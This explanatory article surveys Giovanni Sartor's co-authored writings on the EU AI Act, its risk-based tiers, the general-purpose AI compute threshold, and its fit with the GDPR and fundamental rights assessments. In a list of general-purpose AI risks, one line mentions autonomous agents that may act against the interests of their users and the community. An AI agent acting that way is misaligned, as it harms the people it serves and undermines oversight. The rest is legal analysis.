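# Giovanni Sartor on the EU AI Act and risk-based AI regulation

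## Who is Giovanni Sartor, and what has he written about the AI Act?

Giovanni Sartor is an Italian legal philosopher who has studied artificial intelligence and law since the 1980s. In recent years he has written, usually with co-authors, about the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act is risk-based, meaning that duties grow with the probability and severity of the harm a system may cause. It imposes almost no duties for spam filters and many for software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, and it bans a few uses of AI.

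Sartor is a full professor of philosophy of law in the Department of Legal Studies at the University of Bologna. According to the curriculum vitae on the university's *Giovanni Sartor* page, he took his doctorate at the European University Institute in Florence in 1987, with a dissertation on representing knowledge in legal applications of AI. The Commission proposed the AI Act thirty-four years later. After his doctorate, he worked as an official at the European Court of Justice, as a researcher at Italy's National Research Council, and as professor of jurisprudence in Belfast. He has co-directed the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law* since 1995 and was president of the field's international association from 2009 to 2011. He has also been a part-time professor at the European University Institute since 2006.

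Sartor works on logic and legal theory, where he studies how lawyers reason with rules that have exceptions and how a program might do the same. He also works on the law of computing, including data protection, consumer contracts and liability for automated systems. His writing on the AI Act draws on both fields, combining commentary on the articles with proposals for software that would help to apply them.

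Sartor joined the two in CompuLaw, short for "computable law", a project he led at Bologna with an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council, the EU's funder of basic research. It began in November 2019. Its planned end was October 2024 according to the European University Institute, but the grant ran to 2025 according to the biography on Stanford Law School's *Giovanni Sartor* page. The project started from the problem that automated processes are now too many and too fast for people to watch over directly, according to its description in *Legal protection in the era of infosphere* on CORDIS, the Commission's database of the research it funds. Sartor's answer is to translate legal norms, at least in part, into a form that programs can process, so that a system can take account of the law while it runs.

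The programme is ambitious, but the progress report in CORDIS's *Computable Law*, which covers November 2022 to April 2024, describes more modest pieces of it. The team worked on logics for representing laws and burdens of proof, and on machine learning that detects unfair terms in contracts. It was also developing Claudette, a system that flags suspect clauses in online contracts and privacy policies. CompuLaw was also meant to let individuals and civil society groups use AI to check whether other AI systems comply with the law. Sartor later applied a version of that idea to the public authorities that enforce the AI Act.

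### The texts that bear on the Act

In order of date, with works that carry only a year placed first within it:

- June 2020, with Francesca Lagioia. Sartor (2020), in *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on artificial intelligence*, examined for the European Parliament whether the EU's data protection law leaves room for AI. It predates the Commission's proposal by ten months.
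- 2022, alone. Sartor (2022), in *L'intelligenza artificiale e il diritto*, wrote an introduction to AI and law for Italian readers, with a short section on the proposed Act.
- 2024, with Lagioia. A thirteen-page commentary on Article 86 of the Act, which gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses a high-risk system to take certain decisions about them. It appeared in a Giuffrè commentary on privacy and data protection.
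- November 2024, with Amedeo Santosuosso. Santosuosso and Sartor (2024), in *Decidere con l'IA*, wrote a 250-page book about public legal decisions that people take together with machines.
- 2025, with Hans-W. Micklitz. Micklitz and Sartor (2025), in *Compliance and enforcement in the AIA through AI*, analysed over 45 pages of the *Yearbook of European Law* how companies and authorities are to make the Act work, and where AI could help them.
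- 2025, with Federico Galli and Giuseppe Contissa. A chapter on high-risk systems, "I sistemi ad alto rischio", for Luiss University Press.
- 2025, with Giovanni De Gregorio and Giuseppe Muto. A 26-page chapter on large language models, generative AI and the Act, in the Giuffrè volume *La Disciplina dell'Intelligenza Artificiale*.
- May 2025, with eight others. Brodersen, Caggiano and colleagues (2025), in *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare*, called for sustainable development and use of medical AI, on behalf of the Z-Inspection Initiative.
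- July 2025, with four others. Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, proposed a method for reasoning about what an AI system does to people's rights.
- October 2025, again with De Gregorio and Muto. De Gregorio, Muto and Sartor (2025), in *GPAI e AI Act*, assessed the rules for general-purpose AI in four pages of the *BioLaw Journal*.

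The *BioLaw* paper is part of a forum for which the journal invited lawyers, philosophers, politicians and computer scientists to judge the Act. In *AI Act*, the introduction to the forum, Casonato (2025) reports that most contributors thought regulation important but that their views of the Act ranged from largely favourable to opposed.

The listed texts are not equally good evidence of Sartor's own views, because he wrote only the 2022 book alone. The healthcare paper lists nine authors alphabetically, and Sartor's Bologna colleague Antonino Rotolo is the corresponding author for the fundamental-rights chapter. It is safest to credit each joint text to all its authors.

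Access is worst for the works that deal with the Act in most detail. The 2020 study, the 2022 book, the healthcare paper, the fundamental-rights chapter and the *BioLaw* paper are free to read. The University of Bologna's research repository entry, *Sartor, Giovanni*, lists titles and publishers but no files for the Article 86 commentary, the chapter on high-risk systems and the chapter on large language models, and it offers only an abstract of the Yearbook article. It lists a file for *Decidere con l'IA*, but the university's *Giovanni Sartor* publication list does not mark the book as open access, and booksellers stock it as an ordinary paperback. The public therefore has free access to the short paper on general-purpose AI but not the long chapter, and there is no open counterpart to the three authors' joint chapter on high-risk systems.

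*Il regolamento europeo sull'intelligenza artificiale* (Contissa, Galli and colleagues, 2021) is easily mistaken for Giovanni Sartor's work, but its fourth author is Galileo Sartor. The page headers print only "G. Sartor", both men have worked at the same university, and Contissa and Galli later wrote the chapter on high-risk systems with Giovanni. The CORDIS list of CompuLaw publications confirms that they are two people, since several papers on it have both Sartors as co-authors. The article, published in the online journal *i-lex* in December 2021 by four Bologna researchers, analysed the Commission's proposal, examining the definition of AI, the prohibited practices and the duties for high-risk systems. Its best-known complaint, that the proposal's list of AI techniques was both too broad and too narrow, should therefore not be attributed to Giovanni Sartor.

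De Gregorio, Muto and Sartor all signed the *BioLaw* paper, but the suggested citation on the journal's web page, De Gregorio (2025), *GPAI e AI Act*, omits Muto and Sartor.

### The Act in outline

The Act divides responsibility between two main parties. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is a company or public body that uses the system in its professional work. If a bank buys credit-scoring software, the software company is the provider, the bank is the deployer, and the loan applicant is neither. The 2021 proposal called the deployer a "user", and Contissa and colleagues pointed out that this did not mean the end user, as it would in everyday language.

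Systems then fall into tiers according to what people use them for.

Article 5 prohibits certain practices outright. The standard example is social scoring, which means rating people's trustworthiness from their behaviour and treating them worse for it in unrelated parts of life. The proposal would have banned only public authorities from doing this, but the final Act also bans private actors from doing it.

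High-risk systems are legal under strict conditions. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or because it serves one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk under Annex III. Its provider must meet requirements on data quality, transparency, robustness and human oversight, and must complete a conformity assessment, often carried out by the provider itself, before the system goes on sale. Some deployers must also study the effects on people's fundamental rights before they use the system.

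The next tier down covers systems with transparency duties only. A chatbot must make clear that it is a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. These duties can also apply to high-risk systems, so the tiers overlap more than the usual pyramid diagram suggests. All other systems, such as spam filters, count as minimal-risk, and the Act barely regulates them.

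General-purpose AI models fit badly into a scheme that sorts systems by purpose, since a large language model can do many tasks and other companies can build it into many systems. The Act therefore sets separate rules for them. Their providers must keep technical documentation and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The Act classifies the most capable models as having systemic risk, and the main test is whether training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of those models must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, subject the model to adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it produce harmful or unintended output), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the model against cyberattack. De Gregorio and colleagues explain that the AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models,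 while national authorities supervise most other systems.

### When the duties apply

The EU planned from the start to bring the Act in by stages. In the autumn of 2025, Casonato wrote that the bans and the general-purpose rules already applied and that the high-risk rules would follow in the summers of 2026 and 2027. The EU was already under pressure to wait longer. Meta, Ericsson, Siemens and other large companies had publicly criticised the Act, and Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had asked for a delay to the high-risk provisions.

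The delay came through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the first substantive amendment to the Act. Parliament and the member states' ministers adopted it in June 2026, according to the trade federation Leaseurope. The law firm briefing White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates its publication to 24 July and its entry into force to 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have taken effect. As of December 2026 the timetable is this:

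| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans in Article 5 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The rest of the Act, except provisions with a date of their own |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans, on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems (Annex III) |
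| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

The third row is easy to overlook. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the Omnibus left the general date of application unchanged, and the National Law Review warns companies against reading the amendment as a broad pause. The amendment also adds new bans to the Act, which the Slovenian regulator AKOS sets out. Besides the new dates, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists changes that include a wider legal basis for using personal data to detect bias and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office.

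The postponement is sixteen months for stand-alone systems and a year for systems inside products. Every text listed above predates the Omnibus, and those from 2024 and 2025 were written when the high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. No provider of a high-risk system has yet had to comply with them, so what Sartor and his co-authors wrote about how the duties would work will remain a forecast until at least the end of 2027. The general-purpose rules already apply, but they had been in application for less than three months when the *BioLaw* paper came out.

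## Does the Act's risk-based approach work, in Sartor's view?

Sartor and his co-authors accept the principle behind the AI Act but object to parts of its execution. Micklitz and Sartor describe the principle as giving companies wider duties and more detailed rules as the risk increases. They have two reservations about how the Act treats high-risk systems, and they think general-purpose models fit the scheme badly. De Gregorio and colleagues also criticize the numerical threshold used to decide which of those models get the strictest rules.

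### What the Act means by risk

Article 3(2) defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The relevant harms are those to health, safety and fundamental rights. The formula comes from technical safety work and looks calculable. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, show that each of its parts can be read in several ways, and that the choice of reading can change how a system is classified.

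The Act does not settle whether the probability of harm should be measured for each use of a system or over many uses. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of a million, the risk per conversation looks negligible. Over a year with a million conversations, the chance of at least one such answer is 1 − (1 − 10^-6)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

Severity is even harder to measure, because a lost job, a breach of privacy and a damaged election have no common unit. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking such harms instead of assigning them monetary values.

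Then someone has to combine the two. The obvious method is expected risk, which multiplies the probability of each possible harm by its severity and adds up the results:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

This way of scoring risk can rank a catastrophic but very unlikely harm below a common nuisance. Gasiola and colleagues argue, however, that the Act puts severity first. Their example is the ban on police use of live facial recognition and similar biometric identification in public places, which applies (with exceptions) however often the technology causes harm. Probability matters later, for instance when a provider argues under Article 6(3) that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk in its actual use.

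That last step worries them, because the provider makes the assessment and gains from a low score. A provider could collect little data on harms, observe none, and put their probability at zero. They call this "risk hacking" and recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations at once. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to Legance's *EU Commission launches consultation on draft guidelines for high-risk AI systems* (2026).

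The Act broadly follows the correlation that Micklitz and Sartor describe. Providers of high-risk systems must meet the binding requirements of Articles 8 to 15, which technical standards are to spell out. Systems with transparency duties fall under a single article, Article 50, plus codes of practice. All other systems are covered by voluntary codes of conduct, but Micklitz and Sartor see no incentive for companies to adopt these codes and nobody clearly in charge of checking them. The Act departs from the correlation by giving small firms and start-ups lighter documentation duties even when their systems are high-risk, although faulty hiring software does a rejected applicant the same harm whatever the size of the firm that made it.

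### State of the art and intended purpose

Under Article 8(1), providers must meet the high-risk requirements in light of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Micklitz and Sartor place this lowest of three established standards, below "state of science and technology" and, at the top, "state of the science". It requires a provider to do what the field broadly accepts as good practice, but not to adopt a safeguard that only recent research supports. If researchers publish a better test for bias in hiring software and few companies have taken it up, a provider that relies on the older test can still comply. Micklitz and Sartor find it interesting that neither the European Parliament nor civil society organisations resisted the choice of this standard.

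Inspectors can check accepted practice more easily than the research frontier, and a standard based on accepted practice rises as practice improves. But in AI there is often very little accepted practice, and where there is little, a duty to follow the generally acknowledged state of the art is weak. De Gregorio and colleagues describe the existing ways of evaluating general-purpose AI, including benchmarks, simulated attacks and independent audits, as structurally incomplete. Evaluators lack access to data and models, and they have no good method for estimating later effects on society.

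The other reservation is that Article 8(1) also ties the requirements to a system's "intended purpose", the use the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Micklitz and Sartor conclude that "intended use excludes foreseeable use", so the requirements do not account for what consumers expect of a system or what deployers might do with it beyond the stated purpose.

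This is too strong as a statement about the whole Act. Article 9(2)(b) also requires the provider of a high-risk system to evaluate the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Article 3(13) defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Article 13, on instructions for use, and Article 14, on human oversight, also refer to it. Even Article 8(1), the provision Micklitz and Sartor rely on, requires providers to take the Article 9 risk management system into account. So the maker of a program that ranks job applicants must consider that a hurried recruiter may reject everyone below a certain score without reading their applications.

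Their objection does hold for an earlier step, classification. Annex III lists systems *intended* for sensitive uses, and the provider declares the intention. Suppose a company sells a tool for summarising office documents and can easily foresee that recruiters will use it to rank CVs. The tool is not high-risk, so Article 9 does not require the company to consider that use.

The Act addresses this gap in Article 25(1)(c), under which a deployer that changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one legally becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. Micklitz and Sartor mention this rule as a risk for deployers. It formally closes the gap, but it places the duties on a firm that did not build the tool, may have no access to its training data, and may not know that its legal role has changed.

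### From the 2021 proposal to the final text

The Commission's proposal centred on providers, though it required deployers to follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. Parliament wanted deployers to do more, and Micklitz and Sartor credit its pressure for the final text, which they describe as "double-headed". Deployers of high-risk systems must now also assign competent people to oversee the system, tell workers' representatives before introducing one at work, and tell people when such a system helps to make decisions about them. Some must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment.

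Micklitz and Sartor think this makes sense, since a system's risks depend on where and how someone uses it. A hospital, for example, knows its patients better than a software company does. But they also warn of "kicking the can down the road". Deployers will often be small or medium-sized firms that buy their systems from very large ones, and the smaller firms may end up with both the work and the liability.

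The warning is more persuasive because another of Parliament's amendments failed. Under it, unfair contract terms would not have bound small companies and start-ups when a larger business imposed them unilaterally. This would have given small deployers some protection against suppliers that push their own responsibilities onto them. Only a power for the AI Office to recommend voluntary model terms survived. Deployers also get less technical guidance. Micklitz and Sartor ask why the Act does not address standards on risk management, data governance or accuracy directly to deployers, when it gives them so much more to do.

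Sartor's view of the proposal at the time is hard to establish. Apart from the short section in the 2022 book, there is no known article from 2021–2023 in which he alone assesses the proposal. On 31 May 2021, almost six weeks after the Commission published it, he opened and moderated a conference on the subject. Ruzzi (2021), in *Report on the Conference "AI Regulation in the EU"*, writes that Sartor stressed the importance of academic scrutiny and public debate for the final text, but reports no opinion from him on the proposal's content.

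The panellists were more forthcoming. Francesca Fanucci, of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, said that how serious a risk is can depend on the training data and on where people use the system, and called for continuous risk assessment. Giorgio Resta, a law professor at Roma Tre, objected that the ban on social scoring did not cover companies, although the sharing economy relies heavily on such scores.

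The 2025 chapter on high-risk systems by Galli, Contissa and Sartor may give a fuller judgment, but it is not openly available. Sartor's known position on these systems therefore comes mostly from his article with Micklitz.

### Why general-purpose models fit badly

The risk-based approach requires someone to assess a system's risks before it goes on sale. Micklitz and Sartor point out that this works when the system has a particular purpose, which a large language model does not. The same model can summarise a contract, write disinformation, or help a student write better or cheat. They argue that most of the risk comes from a particular use and not from the model itself, so the measures that reduce it have to come from companies further down the supply chain, either the one that builds the model into a product or the one that uses the product.

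According to Micklitz and Sartor, the Act responds by requiring the model's provider to address general risks, for example by controlling the quality of the training data, and to help downstream companies address specific ones. It also separates models with systemic risk from those without it, in an attempt to reproduce the split between high-risk and other systems. They call the resulting chapter "verbose" and doubt that these models fit easily into the rest of the Act.

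De Gregorio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into four kinds:

- **Malicious use.** People use the technology to produce disinformation, commit fraud or attack computer systems.
- **Malfunction.** The system makes errors in critical settings, or gives distorted results because its training data were unbalanced.
- **Systemic risks.** These affect society and the economy as a whole, and include changes in the labour market, the concentration of development in a few companies, a wider global digital divide, environmental costs, and effects on privacy and copyright.
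- **Loss of control.** Autonomous agents, which combine their own ability to plan with the abilities of the underlying model, may act against the interests of their users and of the community.

The argument that risk arises mainly from later uses fits some risks on the list better than others. It fits fraud and errors in a medical setting, where the deployer can at least watch what happens. It fits the last two kinds much less well, because no single deployer can do anything about the concentration of an industry, and a small firm that runs an agent cannot examine the tendencies the agent acquired in training. These are reasons for putting some duties on the model's developer, as the Act does.

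But they do not make the assessment easier. According to the same paper, these models are too opaque for developers to identify defects in advance and fix them systematically, and monitoring after release has had limited results. A provider that is willing to assess its model before release may therefore not know how to do so.

The paper and the Act also use "systemic" differently. The paper uses it for one of four kinds of risk, while the Act uses "systemic risk" as the legal label for large-scale risks from the most capable models. Recital 110 includes deliberate misuse and problems of control among these risks.

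### The compute threshold

The Act presumes that a model belongs in the strictest class when its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. De Gregorio and colleagues agree with critics who call this reductive. They think the threshold risks being arbitrary and soon out of date. It leaves out the model's architecture, the quality of its data, the context of use and the way several systems interact. Regulators could underrate a small but dangerous model and overrate a large one whose risks never materialise. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, but the three authors see this power as a sign that the approach is unstable. They add that such a rigid criterion could make the rules less predictable and less effective.

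Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, makes a similar criticism. He also says that France and Germany lobbied during the negotiations to keep two European start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below the threshold.

A calculation that is not in the paper shows how quickly the threshold could become outdated. Suppose that each year, better training methods let developers reach the same level of ability with a sixth of the computation. They could then match a model that needs 10^25 operations today with about 1.7 × 10^24 operations in a year and about 2.8 × 10^23 in two years. The later models could do the same things as the first, and cause the same harm, with a small fraction of the computation set as the threshold.

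Developers mostly use better methods to build stronger models rather than to build the same model with less computation, so the strongest models may well stay above the Act's computation threshold. But as methods improve, the amount of computation becomes a less reliable guide to what a model can do.

The criticism does not account for how the threshold works in law. The threshold creates a presumption, and a provider whose model exceeds it can argue under Article 52 that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII, include the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and access to tools, and the number of its users. Several of the factors that De Gregorio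 and colleagues find missing are on that list, so the approach does not rest on a single technical index.

In practice, however, designation by the Commission is slower than notification by the provider. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks if its model meets the threshold, but for a model below it, the Commission must first notice the model, gather evidence and decide. If training methods keep improving, the Commission will have to rely increasingly on the slower route. The threshold was still 10^25 when the paper appeared in October 2025, though a later change by delegated act is possible.

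### Is the Act really risk-based?

Ebers also supports risk-based regulation, but argues that the Act is not truly risk-based. The legislators fixed a list of high-risk uses in advance, with little empirical evidence about which systems cause harm, and Ebers considers the result a political compromise. The list covers harmless tools, such as software that finds duplicates in a dataset, only because someone uses them in a listed sector. Providers can claim an exemption under Article 6(3), but they have to justify and document it.

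Ebers's other main complaint is that the Act does not weigh risks against benefits. EU medical device law lets a manufacturer argue that a device's benefits outweigh its risks. Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act allows the same argument for an opaque diagnostic system, which may be more accurate than a transparent one.

Gasiola and colleagues read the Act differently. They point out that it bans emotion recognition at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons, which makes sense only if the legislators weighed purposes against harms. Both readings can be right, because the legislators weighed benefits when they drew up the categories, but a provider whose system falls into one of them has much less room to do so.

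Micklitz and Sartor mostly worry that the Act's duties may fall short of the risk, because they require only the lowest level of the state of the art and depend on a purpose that the provider defines. Ebers is more concerned about duties that exceed the risk. The two sets of criticisms overlap on general-purpose models and the compute threshold. Ebers is more optimistic that the Act can be fixed, since the Commission can issue guidelines, revise the high-risk list and replace the threshold without new legislation.

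Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, from close to Sartor's own department, propose a more radical remedy in *How to evaluate the risks of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that the May 2023 draft of the Act attached risk to broad fields of use. They would apply the Act's four categories to concrete scenarios instead, so that the same system could be high-risk in one setting and minimal-risk in another.

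Their method borrows from research on climate risk. An assessor considers the hazard (say, biased data), what is exposed to it (a defendant's right to equal treatment), how vulnerable the people concerned are, and the safeguards already in place. These factors interact, so biased data, for example, do more damage where discrimination already exists. From these factors, the assessor estimates likelihood and severity, then uses a grid to find the risk category.

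A second step then tests whether the category is proportionate, using a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

W = (I × Wx) / (C × Wy)

Here I is how much the category's restrictions interfere with the value the system serves, and C is how important it is to protect the competing value in the case at hand. Wx and Wy are the general weights of the two values. In Novelli and colleagues' example, a system that predicts reoffending serves public safety, and the competing value is the principle that people are punished only for their own guilt. With I at 16 and the other three at 4, W is 4. They treat anything from 1 to 4 as proportionate, so the system stays in that category.

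The method is more sensitive to context than a fixed list, but it is less precise than it looks. If the weight of the competing value is lowered from 4 to 2, W becomes 8 and the system's category has to change, even though only a judgment about how much a principle matters has changed. Novelli and colleagues concede that nobody can assign binding numbers to fundamental rights in advance, and offer the figures as an aid to clarity. Like expected risk, their grid can also understate unlikely but serious harms, since it rates a "serious" harm with a likelihood below 20% as minimal risk.

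They recommend scenarios especially for general-purpose AI, as the only way to avoid treating all such models alike. But someone has to think of the scenarios, and a model with open-ended uses has an open-ended number of them. Scenarios would help a bank or a court that already knows what it wants the model to do, but they would help the model's developer much less, because the developer has to assess the model before those users have appeared.

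Sartor did not co-write that paper, though it draws on a quantitative account of proportionality that he published in 2018. In 2025 he wrote the chapter on assessing risks to fundamental rights with Novelli and Antonino Rotolo, who had both worked on the paper. This suggests he is sympathetic to finer-grained risk assessment, but not necessarily that he would replace the Act's fixed list with scenarios.

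## How does Sartor fit the Act together with the GDPR and fundamental rights?

Sartor worked on data protection law before he wrote about the AI Act. In 2020, before the Commission proposed the Act, he and Francesca Lagioia advised the European Parliament that the GDPR could govern AI without major changes, provided that regulators explained how to apply it. His later article with Micklitz uses a central idea from the GDPR. In his paper with De Gregorio and Muto, he is more worried about how the Act and the GDPR fit together.

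### The 2020 study

Machine learning is hard to reconcile with two principles of the GDPR. Under purpose limitation, a company that collects personal data for one purpose may not use them for an incompatible one. Under data minimisation, it may use only the data it needs. But developers want as much data as they can get, and they often discover uses for them only after collecting them.

Sartor and Lagioia think that interpretation can remove most of the conflict. They apply the compatibility test for purpose limitation flexibly and point out that the GDPR already presumes statistical reuse to be compatible. They also distinguish training a model from using it to profile people. A bank that trains a model on old loans is learning general correlations, and they would usually allow this training. When the bank applies the model to a particular customer, it creates new personal data about that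 customer, and its duties under the GDPR begin again.

They argue that a company can sometimes comply with data minimisation by making data harder to link to individuals, for example by replacing names with codes, instead of holding less data. This reading is generous because the GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary, and coded records remain personal data for a company that holds the key.

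Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. A contract, a law or the person's explicit consent can override this right. In their study, Sartor and Lagioia called these exceptions ample. They were unsure whether a company owes the person an individual explanation, which the GDPR mentions only in Recital 71, a non-binding provision. In the options brief published with the study, Sartor proposed a "best-effort" duty for companies to name the factors behind an unfavourable decision. The explanation could be general, but it would have to be good enough for the person to contest the result.

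The study's main criticism of the GDPR is that it is vague. Information about an automated decision must be "meaningful", safeguards "suitable" and technical measures "appropriate". To apply these terms, a company has to weigh its own interests against other people's and predict the risks of a new technology, and it faces heavy fines if it gets this wrong. Sartor expected large companies to exploit the uncertainty and small ones to abandon lawful projects.

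Most of the recommendations therefore concern guidance. Data protection authorities should publish worked examples and give companies advance opinions on request. People should be able to opt out easily and sue collectively. The brief also calls for a debate on which uses of AI to ban outright, because the GDPR deals with individual rights and neglects the wider social effects of mass processing. The Commission proposed a list of prohibited practices the following year, though there is no evidence that the study influenced it.

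The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since settled another question of this kind. To find out whether hiring software discriminates by ethnicity, a company may need data on ethnicity, which the GDPR specially protects. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added to the Act, exceptionally allows providers and deployers to use such data to detect and correct bias. They must show that synthetic or anonymous data would not be enough, and must delete the protected data afterwards. Companies now have conditions they can check, although they can still argue about what is "strictly necessary".

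### Accountability

Micklitz and Sartor apply the GDPR's principle of accountability to the Act, so that a company must comply with the law and be able to prove that it does. (They cite Article 6(2) of the GDPR, but the principle is in Article 5(2).) The company has to set up safeguards and keep evidence of them from the start, whereas under an ordinary prohibition it could wait until an authority accused it of something. The maker of a credit-scoring system, for instance, must run a risk management process and keep the technical documentation for ten years and the system's logs for at least six months.

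The GDPR makes the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data, responsible for the processing, whereas the AI Act divides responsibility between a system's provider and its deployer. A bank that buys a scoring system is usually a controller, so it has to prove that its processing is lawful even though the supplier knows far more about how the system works.

The supplier's paperwork under the Act will only partly help the bank comply with the GDPR. According to *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection*, a training text for data protection professionals, the Act mostly requires providers to deal with technical risks. The GDPR also requires organisational measures, such as limiting how many people can operate a system. The bank can therefore break the GDPR even if the system it uses meets the Act's design requirements.

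Micklitz and Sartor also expect difficulties for the courts. Judges are used to reviewing things companies produce, such as contract terms, sales practices and privacy policies. Accountability would require them to review how a company is organised internally, and there is little precedent for that in EU consumer and data protection law.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from deployers that are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, or companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. Before first using a system, they must describe how and how often they will use it, whom it will affect, what specific harms it could cause, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

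Micklitz and Sartor argue that deployers should be involved because risk depends on context, and that argument applies here too. Their fear that small firms will bear the burden applies to fewer firms here, since most private deployers are exempt from the duty to carry out the assessment. A small firm that buys software to rank job applicants is exempt, for example, but a small private clinic or care home may not be if it provides a public service.

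The Omnibus reduces the work for deployers that are still covered. A deployer that has already written a data protection impact assessment, the GDPR's study of risky processing, may now refer to it or copy the relevant parts. The AI Office must also supply a questionnaire, including through an automated tool. Reusing the earlier assessment avoids duplication, but a bank could be tempted to paste in its privacy analysis and think little about discrimination.

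Ferrigno and colleagues, including Sartor, make a more basic criticism of Article 27. They argue that it addresses rights only indirectly, because the deployer looks for harms and then considers whether those harms affect rights. They would assess the interference with a right directly. If a scoring system treats two similar applicants differently because of where they live, a direct assessment could start from the unequal treatment without first finding a financial loss.

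Their account of what Article 27 requires is less reliable. They include effects on the environment and a detailed plan for reducing harm, but both come from Parliament's 2023 amendments and are not in the adopted article. They also say public bodies must publish the assessment, but the final Act requires them to register only a summary.

Other writers want to extend the assessment. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) proposes a method that combines open questions with a quantified estimate of risk, and suggests using it in providers' conformity assessments too. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) recommends that deployers keep tracking errors and complaints during use, so that they don't just write the assessment once and file it away.

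### A trial on Frisian heathland

Sartor has also taken part in an assessment of this kind. *Lessons Learned in Performing a Trustworthy AI and Fundamental Rights Assessment* (Boonstra, Bruneault and colleagues, 2024), which lists him among its 24 authors, describes a trial that ran from May 2022 to January 2023 in the Dutch province of Friesland. The trial assessed a neural network that uses satellite images to estimate how far grass has overgrown the heath, a sign of nitrogen pollution. Ecologists map the heath on the ground only once every ten or twelve years (the report gives both figures), and the province wanted faster results.

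The team combined two methods, Z-Inspection and the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA). In Z-Inspection, outside experts examine a system with its owners and demand evidence for each claim about it. FRAIA is a questionnaire that Utrecht University developed for the Dutch interior ministry. Its section on rights has seven steps, from identifying the rights at stake to deciding whether the system's aims justify interfering with them. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 15 government projects that used the questionnaire.

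The Friesland team used only two of the seven steps, identifying which rights the system affects and assessing how seriously, and covered the rest through Z-Inspection. They found the official four-level scale of seriousness too complex and discussed ways to reduce the risks instead. They also added rights that the system might promote, chiefly the right to a healthy environment.

Privacy was a minor problem because each pixel covers about ten metres of ground, so nobody could recognise a person in the images. A harder question was whether the province, if it later used the maps to decide on permits for farms or other businesses, could justify a refusal based on a model its officials did not understand. The team treated this as a matter of the right to good administration and called for special care before any such use.

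The technical group found more immediate faults. The developers had trained the model on a few hand-picked areas, and some test areas were so close to the training areas that the accuracy scores may have been too high. They also counted the model as agreeing with an ecologist whenever both put the grass cover on the same side of 50%, which gives little information about land in the middle range. Ecologists had no set way to report mistakes. When the report came out, the province had begun to make improvements and was not using the system, partly because of these concerns.

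The trial is fairly convincing evidence that such assessments can find real problems, but it is a much weaker test of Article 27. The system processed no personal data and made no decisions about individuals, so the rights most often at stake in a credit or welfare case hardly came up. Boonstra and colleagues acknowledge that the assessors were unpaid volunteers who depended on the province's good faith, and that contributions could be uneven. Many of them also belonged to the Z-Inspection initiative, so their praise for the method is not independent.

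The trial also took nine months and a large interdisciplinary team, even though the system was a prototype that maps grass. The province concluded that a full inspection suits complex, high-risk cases and that FRAIA alone would be enough for others. A small clinic could not repeat the trial, which gives some support to Micklitz and Sartor's worry about burdens.

### A refused loan under both laws

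Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. An AI system gives her a low credit score, and the bank turns her down. Credit scoring is on the Act's high-risk list, so once the duties apply, the bank must have assessed the system's effects on rights before using it. But she would not learn from that assessment why she was refused.

If software in effect decided a loan application, Article 22 of the GDPR applies. Even where an exception allows the automated decision, the applicant can usually demand human review, give her own view and contest the outcome. A bank cannot avoid this just by having an employee pass on a credit agency's score. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling (C-634/21), the EU Court of Justice held that the scoring is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

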